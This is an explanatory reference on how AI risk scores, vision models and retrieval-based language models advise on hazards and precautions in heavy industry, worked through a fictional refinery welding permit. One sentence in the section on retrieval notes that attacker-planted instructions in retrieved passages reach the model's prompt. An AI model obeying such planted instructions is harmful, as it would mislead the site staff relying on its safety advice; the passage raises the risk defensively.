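# Assuring AI recommendations in health, safety, security and environment risk management in heavy industry

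## Industrial risk management and the place of an AI recommendation

Many industrial companies have a health, safety, security and environment (HSSE) function to manage the harm that their work can do. Refineries, chemical plants, steelworks, mines and construction sites usually have one, under this name or a shorter one such as HSE or EHS. In recent years some companies have added artificial intelligence software that estimates how risky a job or a site is, identifies hazards and proposes precautions. These proposals are AI recommendations, and someone on the site has to decide whether to follow them.

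The four parts of HSSE share a department, but their harms follow different patterns, which affects how much anyone can learn from past records. Injuries are fairly frequent, so a large company has enough falls, cuts and vehicle crashes in a year to count and compare them. These everyday accidents can kill. Land transport accounted for 22% of the work-related deaths that members of IOGP, the oil and gas producers' association, had reported since 2000, according to an article of about 2020 in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology* (JPT). Major accidents also come under safety, but they are rare, and a plant can run for decades without one. *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017), from Norway's petroleum regulator, the Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA, since renamed Havtil), defines a major accident as an acute incident, such as a fire, an explosion or a large discharge,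 that causes several serious injuries or deaths, serious environmental harm or substantial loss of assets.

Occupational illness develops slowly. A miner who breathes silica dust may fall ill many years later, by which time he may have changed employers. Environmental damage often accumulates, as when small leaks build up in soil or groundwater until somebody samples a well, although the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010 did its damage in a single event. Security differs because it involves an opponent. PSA gives the example of three intruders, with little knowledge and high motivation, who try to break into a supply base and hide explosives in a basket bound for an offshore facility. Such intruders might study where the cameras are, so last year's break-ins are a poor guide to next year's.

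### The welding permit

The rest of this reference uses one invented case. A refinery plans a welding job near a gas detector. The detector is 12 days overdue for its test, and there have been three reports of a hydrocarbon smell. An AI system recommends postponing the job until someone has tested the detector, and adding a portable gas monitor.

The hazard here, the thing that could cause harm, is flammable vapour close to a welding arc. Risk is harder to define, because many companies treat it as likelihood combined with severity, while Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA) defines it as the consequences of an activity together with the uncertainty about them. The PSA definition has an advantage when software produces the numbers, because it includes uncertainty that a single figure can hide. An estimate of one fire in 1,000 jobs looks the same on a screen whether it is based on thousands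 of similar permits or on a guess from three reports of an odd smell.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The smell reports may or may not qualify. If vapour escaped, each report recorded a small release that happened not to ignite, but a site could just as easily log the reports as complaints.

The detector is part of a barrier, which is a measure that prevents a harmful event or limits its effects. PSA distinguishes barriers from what it calls safe and robust solutions, which are design choices that stop problems from arising. For example, sound pipework is a robust solution, while gas detection is a barrier that matters once the pipework leaks. A barrier usually has several elements, which PSA sorts using the phrase "who does what with which equipment". The equipment is the technical element, and *Understanding and managing the non-technical elements of the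 major accident barrier model* (Bunn, 2025) includes detection systems in this category. The "who" is the organisational element, here perhaps a control-room operator who knows what the alarm means, since the detector protects nobody if no one is there to respond. The "does what" is the operational element, which here means stopping the welder and clearing the area.

The detector may still work when its test is 12 days late, but the delay weakens the grounds for assuming that it does. PSA points out that a risk analysis may assume that staff test and maintain the equipment, so late maintenance can worsen the risk picture even when nothing has visibly broken. In its safety newsletter, the drilling contractor Helmerich & Payne (2026) describes the usual response, which is to know the status of each barrier and put compensating measures in place where one has degraded. A portable gas monitor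 is a plausible compensating measure, and it can be placed closer to the weld than a fixed detector is.

A permit to work is a written authorisation for a hazardous job, issued on paper or electronically, and it states the job's conditions and precautions. The IChemE Safety Centre, an industry body for process safety, describes the permit system as a formal recorded process for controlling potentially hazardous work. Britain's regulator is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which shares its initials with the health, safety and environment function it regulates. HSE's *Guidance on permit-to-work systems* (2005) aims to help operators reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?* tells companies that move to electronic permits to train people in the permit process as well as the software. It also warns of permit overload at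 the beginning of a shift and suggests spreading the work out or providing more authorisers at busy times. An AI recommendation about a weld is likely to arrive during this same busy period.

### Which precautions come first

Safety professionals rank precautions by the hierarchy of controls. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US occupational safety institute, gives five levels in order of preference:

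1. elimination, which removes the hazard at its source
2. substitution of something safer
3. engineering controls, such as ventilation, which keep the hazard away from people
4. administrative controls, such as training, job rotation and limits on access
5. personal protective equipment

The levels are ordered by how much they depend on human action. The top three need little of it. Administrative controls need continuous effort from workers and supervisors, and gloves and respirators work only if workers use them correctly every time. A substitute can bring new risks, and NIOSH advises comparing them with the old ones before switching.

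The recommendation for the refinery is fairly low on this list. Postponing the job is an administrative control. The portable monitor is a device, but it only sounds an alarm. It doesn't block the gas or the spark, so a person has to stop welding. Using a bolted joint instead of a weld, or welding in a workshop away from the process units, would rank higher. Finding and stopping the cause of the smell would rank higher still, and neither of the two measures does that. A low ranking doesn't make the recommendation bad. NIOSH notes that elimination and substitution are easiest at the design stage and can be very hard to fit into an existing process. By the time a permit is waiting for a signature, the lower levels may be all that is left. But a person who reviews only the two precautions on the screen may never think to ask about the leak.

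### Occupational safety and major-accident safety

Occupational safety and major-accident safety are separate disciplines. Occupational safety, also called personal safety, deals with harm to individual workers from such things as slips, falls, vehicles and tools. Major-accident safety, which the chemical and refining industries call process safety, deals with fires, explosions and toxic releases. Companies have often treated their occupational safety record as evidence about their major-accident safety.

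The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. Eight months earlier, the site had reported a "best ever" injury rate to a visiting BP executive. Yet its losses of containment, meaning escapes of material from pipes and vessels, had risen from 399 a year in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found in its 2007 final report that BP tracked this number but did not manage it. The refinery's health, safety, security and environment (HSSE) plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months.

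Part of the explanation is what the injury rate measures. The standard American figure is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers a year, at 2,000 hours each:

rate = recordable cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

A site with 1,000 full-time workers and ten recordable cases in a year has a rate of 1.0. Nearly all of those cases will be falls, strains and cuts, so holding the handrail lowers the rate, regardless of the condition of the relief valves. BP's rate included deaths but, as the CSB noted, counted each one the same as an injury. James Baker's independent panel reviewed BP's American refineries and concluded, in a statement quoted by CBS News, that the company had mistaken improving injury rates for acceptable process safety.

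Major accidents are too rare for counting them to reveal much about how safe a process unit is. A hypothetical unit with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident each year has a 99.0% chance (0.999 to the power of 10) of going ten years without one. For a unit ten times as dangerous, the chance is 90.4% (0.99 to the power of 10). Ten accident-free years are therefore only about 1.1 times as likely at the safer unit, which makes them almost no evidence of which unit is safer.

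Process safety therefore relies on measures that change sooner. A leading indicator, such as the number of overdue safety tests, is measured before harm occurs. A lagging indicator, such as an injury count, records something that has already gone wrong. The CSB classes near misses as lagging indicators, because a near miss shows that a safeguard has already failed, and it recommends watching both kinds of indicator. By this classification, the refinery's overdue detector test is a leading indicator, and the smell reports, if they count as near misses, are lagging ones. After Texas City, the American Petroleum Institute created a standard for these indicators, RP 754, first issued in 2010. It sorts process safety indicators into four tiers, two suitable for public reporting and two for use inside a plant, according to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*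 (2025).

An AI model trained on injury records will mostly learn about injuries. Its scores may be accurate for injuries and still give almost no indication of the chance of an explosion, so the first question to ask about any risk score is which event it predicts.

### Advice and control

Some industrial AI systems act on equipment, while others only advise. In *3 ways AI advances health, safety, and sustainability in the energy industry*, the oilfield services company SLB promotes products that automate directional drilling and use live data from the well to adjust the path of the drill. JPT's *Automation, AI Enhance Management of HSE Risks and Incidents* describes a model in which Petronas, the Malaysian oil company, has invested since 2019. The model uses historical data to predict HSE risks and incidents in the company's projects and prescribes control measures, which people still have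 to carry out. Colin Chambers and colleagues have studied how British industry uses AI, and their study is on the November 2025 conference programme in IChemE's *Safety and Loss Prevention*.

When a controlling system is wrong, a valve or a drill bit moves, and engineers guard against that with limits and independent shutdown systems. When an advisory system is wrong, a person has a chance to notice, and the main difficulty with advice is that they may not. The boundary between control and advice also depends on how a company sets up its systems. The system in the welding case only advises, but it would have some control over the job if the refinery's permit software refused to issue the welding permit until someone had closed the AI recommendation, even though it touches no equipment. *AI-PSM* (2024), a conference paper on AI in process safety management, sorts uses along similar lines,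 using a scheme of four roles for AI from Thomas Malone of MIT to separate the safer roles from the riskier ones.

Such an adviser commonly includes three kinds of software. A classifier trained on past cases with known outcomes assigns a new case to a category, often with a probability. A language model generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Document retrieval searches a store of procedures, permits and reports and passes the relevant passages to a person or to the language model. DNV's *Learn how AI is being used in the HSE field* lists the analysis of past incidents and near misses first among the uses of AI, with language processing after it.

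### From data to action

The chain from records to a changed job has eight links: data, risk score, draft recommendation, explanation, risk rating, approval, action and monitoring.

In the refinery, the data are the detector's test record, the smell reports and the permit application. A model uses them to compute a risk score, which estimates how likely a harmful event is for this job. The system drafts the recommendation to postpone the weld and add a monitor, with an explanation that might cite the overdue test and the smells. The hazard rating then covers the likelihood and severity of the fire that the recommendation addresses, and the recommendation rating covers the harm that could result if the refinery acts on a wrong recommendation. Even a postponement could cause harm if the weld were meant to repair something that was getting worse.

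The approver, a competent person with the authority to decide, then accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation. The company keeps its legal duties whatever the software proposed. If the approver agrees, someone tests the detector and brings the monitor. Afterwards, site staff check whether the precautions worked and whether the system's later advice stays accurate.

A fault early in the chain can be invisible at the end. Before the 2005 explosion, the Texas City unit had released flammable material through the same blowdown system eight times. The CSB found that three of those releases were missing from BP's databases and that the company had investigated only two as safety incidents. If the refinery's smell reports had also gone unrecorded, the score would be lower, the draft might mention only a late test, and the approver would see little to question in the permit.

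### What assurance means here

The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process or organisation, which in the case of AI is trustworthiness. In this report, "AI recommendation assurance" means the evidence and controls that justify relying on an AI system's recommendations. The phrase is descriptive and not an established term.

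AI recommendation assurance means checking the software's own output. It is easily confused with the industry's existing practice of "HSE assurance", which ordinarily means checking that a company's safety work is sound. AI can help plan those checks. JPT's *Data-Driven HSE Assurance Program Provides Effective Risk Management* describes a predictive model paired with a tool that proposes which checks to make.

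JPT's *Trust in AI for HSE* stresses the need to establish users' trust. A system that nobody trusts will do no good, but people can also trust a system that does not deserve it, just as BP's managers trusted their injury rate. Assurance is not always independent either, since the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts the firms that develop AI among those who can carry it out. For the welding permit, useful evidence would include a test of how often the system misses an overdue detector, and a useful control would be a rule against issuing a permit on the system's recommendation alone.

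## How safety records and sensor signals become risk scores

The refinery's software has to turn a detector's test record, three smell reports and a permit application into a risk score. Industrial sites use two methods for this. Incident prediction uses past records to estimate the chance of harm during a coming job, week or quarter. Live detection uses cameras and sensors to find a hazard that already exists, such as gas in the air or a person behind a reversing truck. Both usually produce a flag on someone's screen, and its usefulness depends largely on how rare the event is.

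### Predicting incidents from records

A company that builds a predictor first chooses its inputs. *The 3-Tier Integrated Technology Risk Model for Occupational Safety and Health* (Pesina and Madkaikar, 2026) lists most of the usual ones: incident and near-miss reports, safety observations, audit results, training records, maintenance logs, production schedules and environmental sensor data. The framework is conceptual and has not been tested on real incidents, but the list is sensible. A refinery would add permits, which, like schedules, describe work that has not happened yet.

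Much of this material is free text, which has to be converted into columns before a predictor can use it. If one worker writes "rotten eggs by the pump" and another writes "H2S odour", both entries should go in the same column. Older software matches words against a list. In the master's thesis *Automated Hazard Detection in Construction Sites Using Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Sahraoui (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o models to summarise causes, injury types and contributing factors in 100 accident reports. The reports were sampled from 28,000 in the records of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator.

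Every input also has to exist before the event. A report written after a fire will mention the burns and the ambulance. A model trained on those details will do well in testing but be useless for assessing a work permit, which is issued before the work starts. *AI-based Prediction of Independent Construction Safety Outcomes from Universal Attributes* (2019) avoids this problem by using only attributes that a person could have observed beforehand.

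The company then chooses the outcome, the event whose chance the score estimates. Published models predict very different outcomes. The 2019 construction model predicts four categories of safety outcome. Its data come from injury reports, so every case is already an incident, and the model can estimate what sort of injury a job might cause but not whether the job will cause one. Dinesh, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Using Multi-class Classifiers to Predict Injuries and Identify Leading Indicators*, use mine safety reports to predict injuries to the ankle, back, eye, hand, knee and shoulder. Neither model would help much with the welding permit, where the relevant outcome is a gas release.

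An outcome also needs a time window. An event that happens once a year falls in one month out of twelve (8%) but in one quarter out of four (25%). *Temporal machine learning for predicting accidents and violations in the mining industry* (Kelley and Roghanchi, 2026) uses quarters because monthly data would have left almost every entry empty. The longer window makes the warning less specific. A mine manager learns that a machinery accident is likely at some point in the next three months, which might justify retraining a crew but is too vague to justify stopping a particular job.

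Training means adjusting a model's weights until its outputs match past outcomes as closely as possible. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, each input multiplies the odds of the outcome by some factor. Suppose that the refinery's model starts an average permit at a 0.2% chance of a gas release, that an overdue detector test doubles the odds, and that three smell reports multiply them by eight. For the welding permit:

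odds = (0.002 ÷ 0.998) × 2 × 8 = 0.032

This is a probability of about 3.1%. An overdue detector test raises the score because a unit that is behind on these tests may be behind on other maintenance too, not because the overdue test causes leaks. Tree-based models and neural networks allow inputs to interact, so a smell could count for more when the detector's test is overdue, but they need more data and their factors are harder to read.

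When accidents are rare, a model can fit past data very well by always predicting that nothing will happen. To counter this, Kelley and Roghanchi generated synthetic positive cases by interpolating between real ones, until positives made up 50% to 70% of the training data. Adding synthetic positives makes the model's raw outputs far too high, so they need correcting before anyone reads them as probabilities. Sun, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Imbalanced Safety Data Using Extended Accident Triangle*, instead weight individual cases differently, based on the old theory that many minor incidents lie beneath each serious one (the accident triangle). They report robust improvements across several algorithms.

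A fair test uses data from a later period than the training data. If a developer shuffles the records and holds back a random tenth, the model may be trained on March and May and tested on April, which is much easier than forecasting. Kelley and Roghanchi held back the most recent 10% of their data. Yapi, Latouche and colleagues (2025), in *A new machine learning framework for occupational accidents forecasting*, used a sliding window. They trained on one period, tested on the next, then moved both periods forward and repeated the process. This imitates a company that retrains its model as new records come in.

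The last step turns a probability into a flag. Yapi and colleagues estimate the chance of at least one accident in a department on each coming day, using the latest safety inspections, past accidents and the calendar. They flag any day whose probability exceeds a threshold and label a week risky if it contains a flagged day. In their example, with a threshold of 0.6, one department scored 0.65 on a Thursday, so that week was labelled risky, and one accident happened during it. The department scored zero on every day of the following week and had no accidents.

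### What a rare event does to the flags

Suppose the refinery issues 10,000 permits a year, and 20 of them would lead to a gas release if nobody intervened. The model flags 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,980.

| | Would lead to a release | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 499 | 515 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 9,481 | 9,485 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 16 ÷ 515, or 3.1%. Recall is the share of real cases that the model catches, here 16 ÷ 20, or 80%. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.06 for this model. Accuracy, the share of all permits that the model gets right, is 95%, but it is nearly worthless as a measure because a program that never flagged anything would reach 99.8%.

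Despite the model's low precision, its flags can be good enough to trigger a check, though nowhere near good enough to stop a job. A flagged permit is about 74 times as likely to lead to a release as an unflagged one, and the refinery would have to review 32 flags for each release it caught. If a review takes 20 minutes, that is under 11 hours of work per release caught, which is a small effort. But if each flag delays a job by a day, the refinery loses 499 days of work a year to false alarms, and managers will probably turn the system off.

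A test can overstate a model's precision if dangerous permits make up a larger share of the test set than they do in practice. A developer might test the model on 1,000 old permits, half of which led to a release. The model would catch 400 of the 500 releases and wrongly flag 25 of the other 500 permits, so its precision would be 400 ÷ 425, or 94%. The same model's precision is 3.1% on the real permits, where releases are much rarer. To reach even 50% precision on those permits at the same recall, the model could wrongly flag no more than 16 of the 9,980 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.16%.

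A score is calibrated if the event happens as often as the score implies, so about 3 in 100 permits with a score of 3% would lead to a release. Calibration is separate from ranking, because a model can rank permits perfectly and still give every one of them a probability ten times too high. A screen that shows "80%" beside a flagged permit because the model catches 80% of releases is misleading, since the chance that this permit leads to a release is about 3%.

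Even these figures would be imprecise in practice, because 20 releases is a small sample. Catching 16 of 20 gives a 95% confidence interval for recall of about 58% to 92%.

### Results from mines and other workplaces

Kelley and Roghanchi trained neural networks on an unusually large public dataset from the US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). It contained 267,455 accident records and nearly three million violations when they copied it in June 2025, but they discarded everything before 2010. Each network's input is a mine's history as a sequence of quarters. The researchers tuned the networks on underground coal mines, mainly to predict machinery accidents and one common violation.

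For machinery accidents, the best average F1 score was 0.48. One version of the model reached a recall of 86% but had lower precision, while another reached a precision of 73% but had lower recall. Violations were easier to predict, with a best F1 of 0.74, partly because they are far more common and their timing follows that of inspections.

The results were much worse for other accidents and other mines. The researchers tested the ten most cited accident types in each of six kinds of mine, 60 tests in all. Precision and recall both fell below 50% in 44 tests (73%), and both exceeded 50% in only two. For violations, both fell below 50% in 24 of the 60 tests and both exceeded it in 12. Even the weak models beat random guessing, so the records contain some signal. But these were the most frequent accident types. The machinery accidents appeared in 3% to 9% of the underground coal data, at least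 15 times the rate of releases in the refinery example. Kelley and Roghanchi intend their models to aid a mining engineer, not to serve as the sole alert system, which seems about right.

Yapi and colleagues are more optimistic, and report that every algorithm they tried reliably identified high-risk periods. However, their measure is easier to satisfy, since a weekly label can be correct even when the model has picked the wrong day. Picking the wrong day hardly matters when planning inspections, but it matters a lot when deciding whether to weld on a particular day.

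Errors also arise earlier, when software sorts the reports. The review *Predicting occupational injury causal factors using text-based analytics* describes a comparison of six methods for categorising injury narratives, in which the best had an average F1 of 0.62. Language models may well do better now, but any misfiled report still enters the predictor as if it were correctly categorised.

### Cameras

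Traditional camera systems work in stages. One program finds the people and machines in an image, another estimates the distance between them, and a rule raises an alarm if the distance is too small. Engineers have to write each rule, train each detector on labelled images from similar sites and adjust each threshold to the camera's position. A vision-language model, which takes an image and a written question and answers in text, could replace all of this. A supervisor could ask it whether anyone is standing inside the excavator's swing zone.

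Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, on this kind of hazard. The test used 355 pairs of images that differed only in the worker's position, which was close to the excavator in one image and well clear of it in the other. The models called 74% and 100% of the safe images hazardous.

Poor eyesight was not the cause. Zhou could recover the worker's position from the models' internal activations fairly well, and in most pairs (79% and 73%) the dangerous image did get the higher hazard score. The trouble lay in how the models reached a decision, which Zhou describes with a simple equation:

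score = b + Δ × r + noise

Here r is 1 if the worker is near the excavator and 0 if he is far away, Δ is how much standing close adds to the score, and b is the average score of a far image. The model outputs "hazard" whenever the score is above zero. If b is well above zero, the model will output "hazard" for safe images however well it distinguishes near from far. Most of b seems to come from a worker and an excavator appearing in the same image, since Qwen's hazard rate fell to 11% when Zhou removed the worker.

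A higher threshold is the obvious remedy, but Zhou found that feeding the model's internal estimate of position into the decision works somewhat better. At the same sensitivity, this reduced the share of safe scenes on which Qwen raised a false alarm from 64% to 42%.

Larger and newer models do better on questions about hazards. Zhou cites an earlier test in which GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5 judged whether construction scenes were safe with 53% and 48% accuracy, close to chance. *SafeSceneReason* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested models that were current in July 2026 on 1,000 questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 88.7% correctly. On the 84 questions about identifying hazards, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 89%, Claude Fable 5 scored 77% and Kimi K2.6 scored 54%. Training on safety material also raised a small Qwen model's overall score from 37% to 89%, although hazard identification remained its weakest category.

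Watching a yard differs from taking a multiple-choice exam, though, because there is no short list of answers and nearly all the footage shows nothing wrong. Real footage is also less clear than exam material. For *SteelBench*, Yarrabothula, Chawla and colleagues (2026) cut 1,345 clips from 149 hours of steel-plant video, in which workers appear as distant figures amid dust, steam and glare. The best of nine models identified the worker's action 42.6% of the time, against 84.6% for people. Even when models identified the action correctly, they misjudged safety in 37% to 58% of cases. The researchers also found that if a model helps to label the test clips and nobody audits the labels, models of the same family can score up to 17 percentage points too high. *iSafetyBench* (2025), which used 1,100 industrial clips, also found that eight models were weak on hazardous activities in particular.

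Models also differ in the kinds of errors they make. In *SafeBuild-Bench* (2026), a construction test, Kimi-K2.5's major failures were mostly hazards that sounded plausible but did not meet the test's criteria (52.0%) and false alarms in safe scenes (30.9%). Missed hazards made up 70.7% of the failures of a small Qwen model, which often answered that the scene was safe. A site that swaps one model for another could therefore go from too many alarms to too few without any change in overall accuracy.

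People also miss many hazards. Sahraoui cites estimates that up to 57% of those on construction sites go unrecognised. A mediocre camera system may still be worth having if it catches hazards that people miss and doesn't overwhelm them with alarms.

### Gas detectors, wearables and gates

A fixed detector for flammable gas reports the concentration as a percentage of the lower explosive limit, the lowest concentration in air that will burn. Sites commonly set a first alarm at around 20% of that limit and a second, higher one that may start a shutdown. The detector measures only the air that reaches it, so it can miss a leak if a breeze carries the gas away. This is one reason to put a portable monitor beside welding work.

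Emissions sensors play a similar role in environmental monitoring. An analyser in a chimney measures pollutants continuously, and infrared cameras can show escaping methane, which is invisible to the eye. Calculating the emission rate in kilograms per hour from the camera images requires an estimate of the wind, which introduces much of the error.

Wearable devices monitor individual workers. An accelerometer can detect the jolt of a fall and the stillness after it, although a dropped device produces much the same pattern. Heart rate and skin temperature give a rough indication of heat strain, and radio tags can warn a driver that someone is behind the truck. The tags also record each person's location throughout the day, so worker surveillance law applies.

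Site-access systems check badges against training records, permits and closed areas. They can flag a welder whose certificate has lapsed or a person in a closed area. They also supply the headcount in an evacuation, which will be wrong if two people entered on one badge.

Signals like these are most useful in combination. Gas at 5% of the explosive limit would not trigger an alarm by itself, but it is more of a concern when the access system shows a welder 10 metres away and the permit system shows a hot-work job about to start. A scoring model can use all three signals if the refinery has connected the systems and synchronised their clocks.

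### How many alarms a person can handle

Alarm overload was a known problem in process plants long before they had AI. The two main references are EEMUA 191, a British industry guide, and the American standard ISA-18.2. Both give about one alarm every ten minutes as a rate that one control-room operator can probably handle in steady operation. ISA-18.2 equates this to roughly 150 alarms a day and sets the manageable maximum at about 300. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as a flood, in which operators start to miss things.

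Cameras can easily exceed these limits. Suppose a site runs 20 cameras and software checks one image from each every minute, or 1,200 images an hour. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 12 alarms an hour, which is the ISA maximum. At the 74% rate that Zhou measured, the software would produce 888 alarms an hour if every image showed a worker standing safely away from an excavator. A usable system has to merge repeated alarms about the same scene.

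The refinery's 515 permit flags a year come to fewer than two a day, far below any alarm limit, but for every correct flag about 31 are false. The alarm standards count alarms per operator, so a permit approver can be well within the limit and still have good reason to expect the next flag to be wrong.

### How the data mislead

Under-reporting makes sites and jobs look safer than they are. If two sites each have 100 near misses a year, but one reports 80 and the other reports 20, the site that reports more will look four times as dangerous. Without the three smell reports, the weld permit would have scored 0.4% instead of 3.1%. If managers use the scores to judge crews, they give people a reason to stop reporting. The bias is probably smaller for injuries, because American mines, for instance, must report them to MSHA within ten days or face penalties. Reports of smells and near misses depend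 much more on goodwill. Relying more on records that software creates automatically, such as overdue tests, partly reduces the bias.

Major accidents pose the opposite problem, because almost everyone reports them but they are rare. *Predictive Modeling for Occupational Safety Outcomes and Days Away from Work Analysis* reports 16,394 non-fatal lost-time injuries and 104 deaths in American mines from 2015 to 2018, or about 158 injuries per death, and explosions caused only a small share of those deaths. Kelley and Roghanchi's training process failed entirely when a category had about ten or fewer positive cases, and few companies have had ten explosions. ISHN's trade-press article *Artificial intelligence may not help predict oil and gas incidents* likewise concludes that major oil and gas incidents are too rare for models that rely on data alone.

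The usual workaround is to predict something more frequent that happens earlier in the chain of events, as the refinery does with gas releases. If one release in 100 ignites, 20 releases a year mean a fire about every five years. The model would then have 20 cases a year to train on, but its predictions would not account for whatever makes some releases ignite.

Injury rates are a poor substitute. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, examined the standard American one, the total recordable incident rate. They treat a year's count as one draw from a range of possible counts, and calculate the range that is likely to contain the true rate. For rare events their formula simplifies to roughly this, where x is the number of cases:

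95% interval = x + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(x + 0.96)

Ten cases among 1,000 full-time workers give a rate of 1.0, with an interval from 0.54 to 1.84. Hallowell and colleagues calculate that a company needs about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 people working for a year, to justify reporting a rate of 1.0 to one decimal place.

They also found that recordable injuries occur almost entirely at random and have no discernible association with deaths. This finding deserves more caution than it usually gets, because the reported size of the dataset is implausible. The article gives it as 3.26 trillion hours, from a collaboration with ten construction companies, and the 2020 report by Hallowell and colleagues that preceded it gives a span of 17 years. Those figures would require about 96 million full-time workers every year. If the true total is 3.26 billion hours, the workforce comes to a believable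 96,000, but the data would then contain perhaps 160 deaths (at around ten per 100,000 workers a year, roughly the rate in American construction). Failing to find a pattern among so few deaths is weaker evidence that none exists. The argument about confidence intervals does not depend on this data. ENR, an American construction magazine, reported that the research excited safety professionals who already suspected that the obsession with the rate had gone too far.

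When a model's target is a site's injury rate, as with the drilling models in *Application of machine learning modeling for the upstream oil and gas industry*, much of what it is built to predict may be noise. The same noise weakens the common claim that an AI system reduced injuries. Suppose the site with ten cases installs an AI system and has five the next year. If both years were equally safe, the 15 cases would still split at least as unevenly as ten and five about 30% of the time by chance.

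Successful prevention also distorts the training data, because it removes the outcome that the model is trained to predict. Suppose the refinery acts on all 515 flags and prevents all 16 releases. Its records will show 515 flagged permits with no release and four releases among the unflagged permits, so measured precision will fall from 3.1% to zero. If the company retrains the model on that year's records, smells and overdue tests will appear to lower the risk of a release. The refinery can reduce this distortion by recording what people found when they acted, so that a failed detector or a reading on the portable monitor counts as a correct flag. Ignoring a random sample of flags would give cleaner data, but no refinery could defend doing that when the hazard is a gas release.

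Sensors tend to fail in abnormal conditions, which is also when the risk score matters most. A catalytic gas sensor, a common older design, burns a little gas on a heated bead and measures the heat. Burning needs oxygen, so the reading can fall back towards zero in a very rich cloud of gas. Silicone vapour can also coat the bead and disable the sensor with no outward sign. A dead sensor and clean air both appear as zero in the data, which is the main concern with a detector that is 12 days overdue for its test. Cameras can also fail when they are needed, for example when a steam leak hides the scene. A model trained on years of normal operation has few examples of several instruments failing at once.

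A model can also become outdated while every sensor works. Kelley and Roghanchi dropped the records from before 2010 because new regulations had changed the factors behind accidents and violations. At a refinery, the cause might be a different crude oil, a new maintenance contractor or a reporting app that makes it easier to log a smell. The app could double the number of reports in a month without any change in the plant. Precision can fall even if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same. If better maintenance cuts the releases from 20 to 10, 8 of about 507 flags would be correct, and precision would drop to 1.6%. The refinery would need to monitor for drift to know which of these changes had happened.

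In security, intruders can adapt to the model, which has learned mainly from those who were caught. An intruder with a borrowed badge leaves an ordinary access record, and one who trips the fence sensor every night for two weeks may cause the guards to stop responding. Employees adapt too, usually without malice. Once a maintenance crew notices that the word "smell" on a permit application gets the job postponed, some of them will leave it out.

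## How language models draft hazards and control measures

A risk score of 3.1% gives the approver a reason to check the welding permit more carefully, but it does not identify the hazards or the precautions needed. Planners have traditionally written these from checklists, old permits and experience. A language model can now draft them from the job description in seconds.

The crudest method is to paste the job description into a chatbot and ask for a list of hazards. Fraunhofer IKS warns in *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* that such one-shot prompts often produce output that is inconsistently structured and hard to trace. The chatbot also has no access to the refinery's records, so it would probably give sound general advice about welding near hydrocarbons but fail to mention the overdue detector test.

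### Retrieval, drafting and checking

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, which adds document retrieval to the language model. The retrieval software first cuts procedures, permits and incident reports into passages. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The job description gets a vector too, and the software ranks the passages by how closely they align with it:

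cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

A similarity of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they have no relation. If vectors had only two numbers, a permit at (3, 4) and a smell report at (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

A similarity search should find the report of "rotten eggs by the pump" even if the permit application only mentions odours. It is much worse at finding the overdue gas detector test. The software has to subtract one date from another to calculate that the test is 12 days late, and a similarity search may well return a page on how to test gas detectors instead. Facts like this should come from a direct query to the maintenance database.

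The prompt then contains the job description, the retrieved passages and instructions, which typically ask for each hazard with its causes, existing barriers and proposed precautions. The passages make a site-specific draft more likely but don't guarantee one. If the search finds a relevant record 90% of the time, and the model uses a record in its prompt 90% of the time, the record reaches the draft 81% of the time. Retrieval also adds whatever the passages contain to the prompt, including any instructions an attacker has planted in them.

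A well-designed prompt also includes an instruction to cite a passage for each claim. A simple program can confirm that the cited passage was in the prompt. Confirming that the passage supports the claim is harder and requires a person or a second model.

In the last step, the software compares the draft with the site's own rules. If the refinery requires continuous gas monitoring for any welding within 15 metres of a hydrocarbon pump, the software can send back a draft that omits this precaution.

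### HARNESS

*HARNESS* (Das, Wiggins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind for US Department of Energy sites that handle dangerous materials and equipment. The system's developers work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and its intended users are work planners and subject experts at the department's national laboratories. Work at these sites differs from work at a refinery.

The archive behind HARNESS holds 65,107 documents from 1990 to 2024, including incident reports, injury records and lessons learned. Half of them have fewer than 678 words, but the longest has 63,337, which is too long to be much use in a prompt unless it is split into passages.

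A planner submits a work plan, and OpenAI's GPT-4o summarises it and works out what to search for. It splits a complicated request into simpler ones and writes several paraphrases of each, keeping those with a cosine similarity of at least about 0.8 to the original. The software searches the archive with every paraphrase and discards passages that score below 0.5. Another model, a cross-encoder, then processes the request together with each remaining passage and reranks the passages by relevance. This is slower than comparing vectors but usually more accurate. The top passages go into GPT-4o's prompt.

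Several agents, each a program with one narrow task, work on the results under a central coordinator. One lists what could fail, with causes and effects. Another extracts pairs of hazards and controls and checks how well the controls cover the hazards. A third links the proposed precautions to the laboratory's management system and to outside regulations, and the last assembles the report. Experts can correct the output, and Das and colleagues intend these corrections to improve later predictions.

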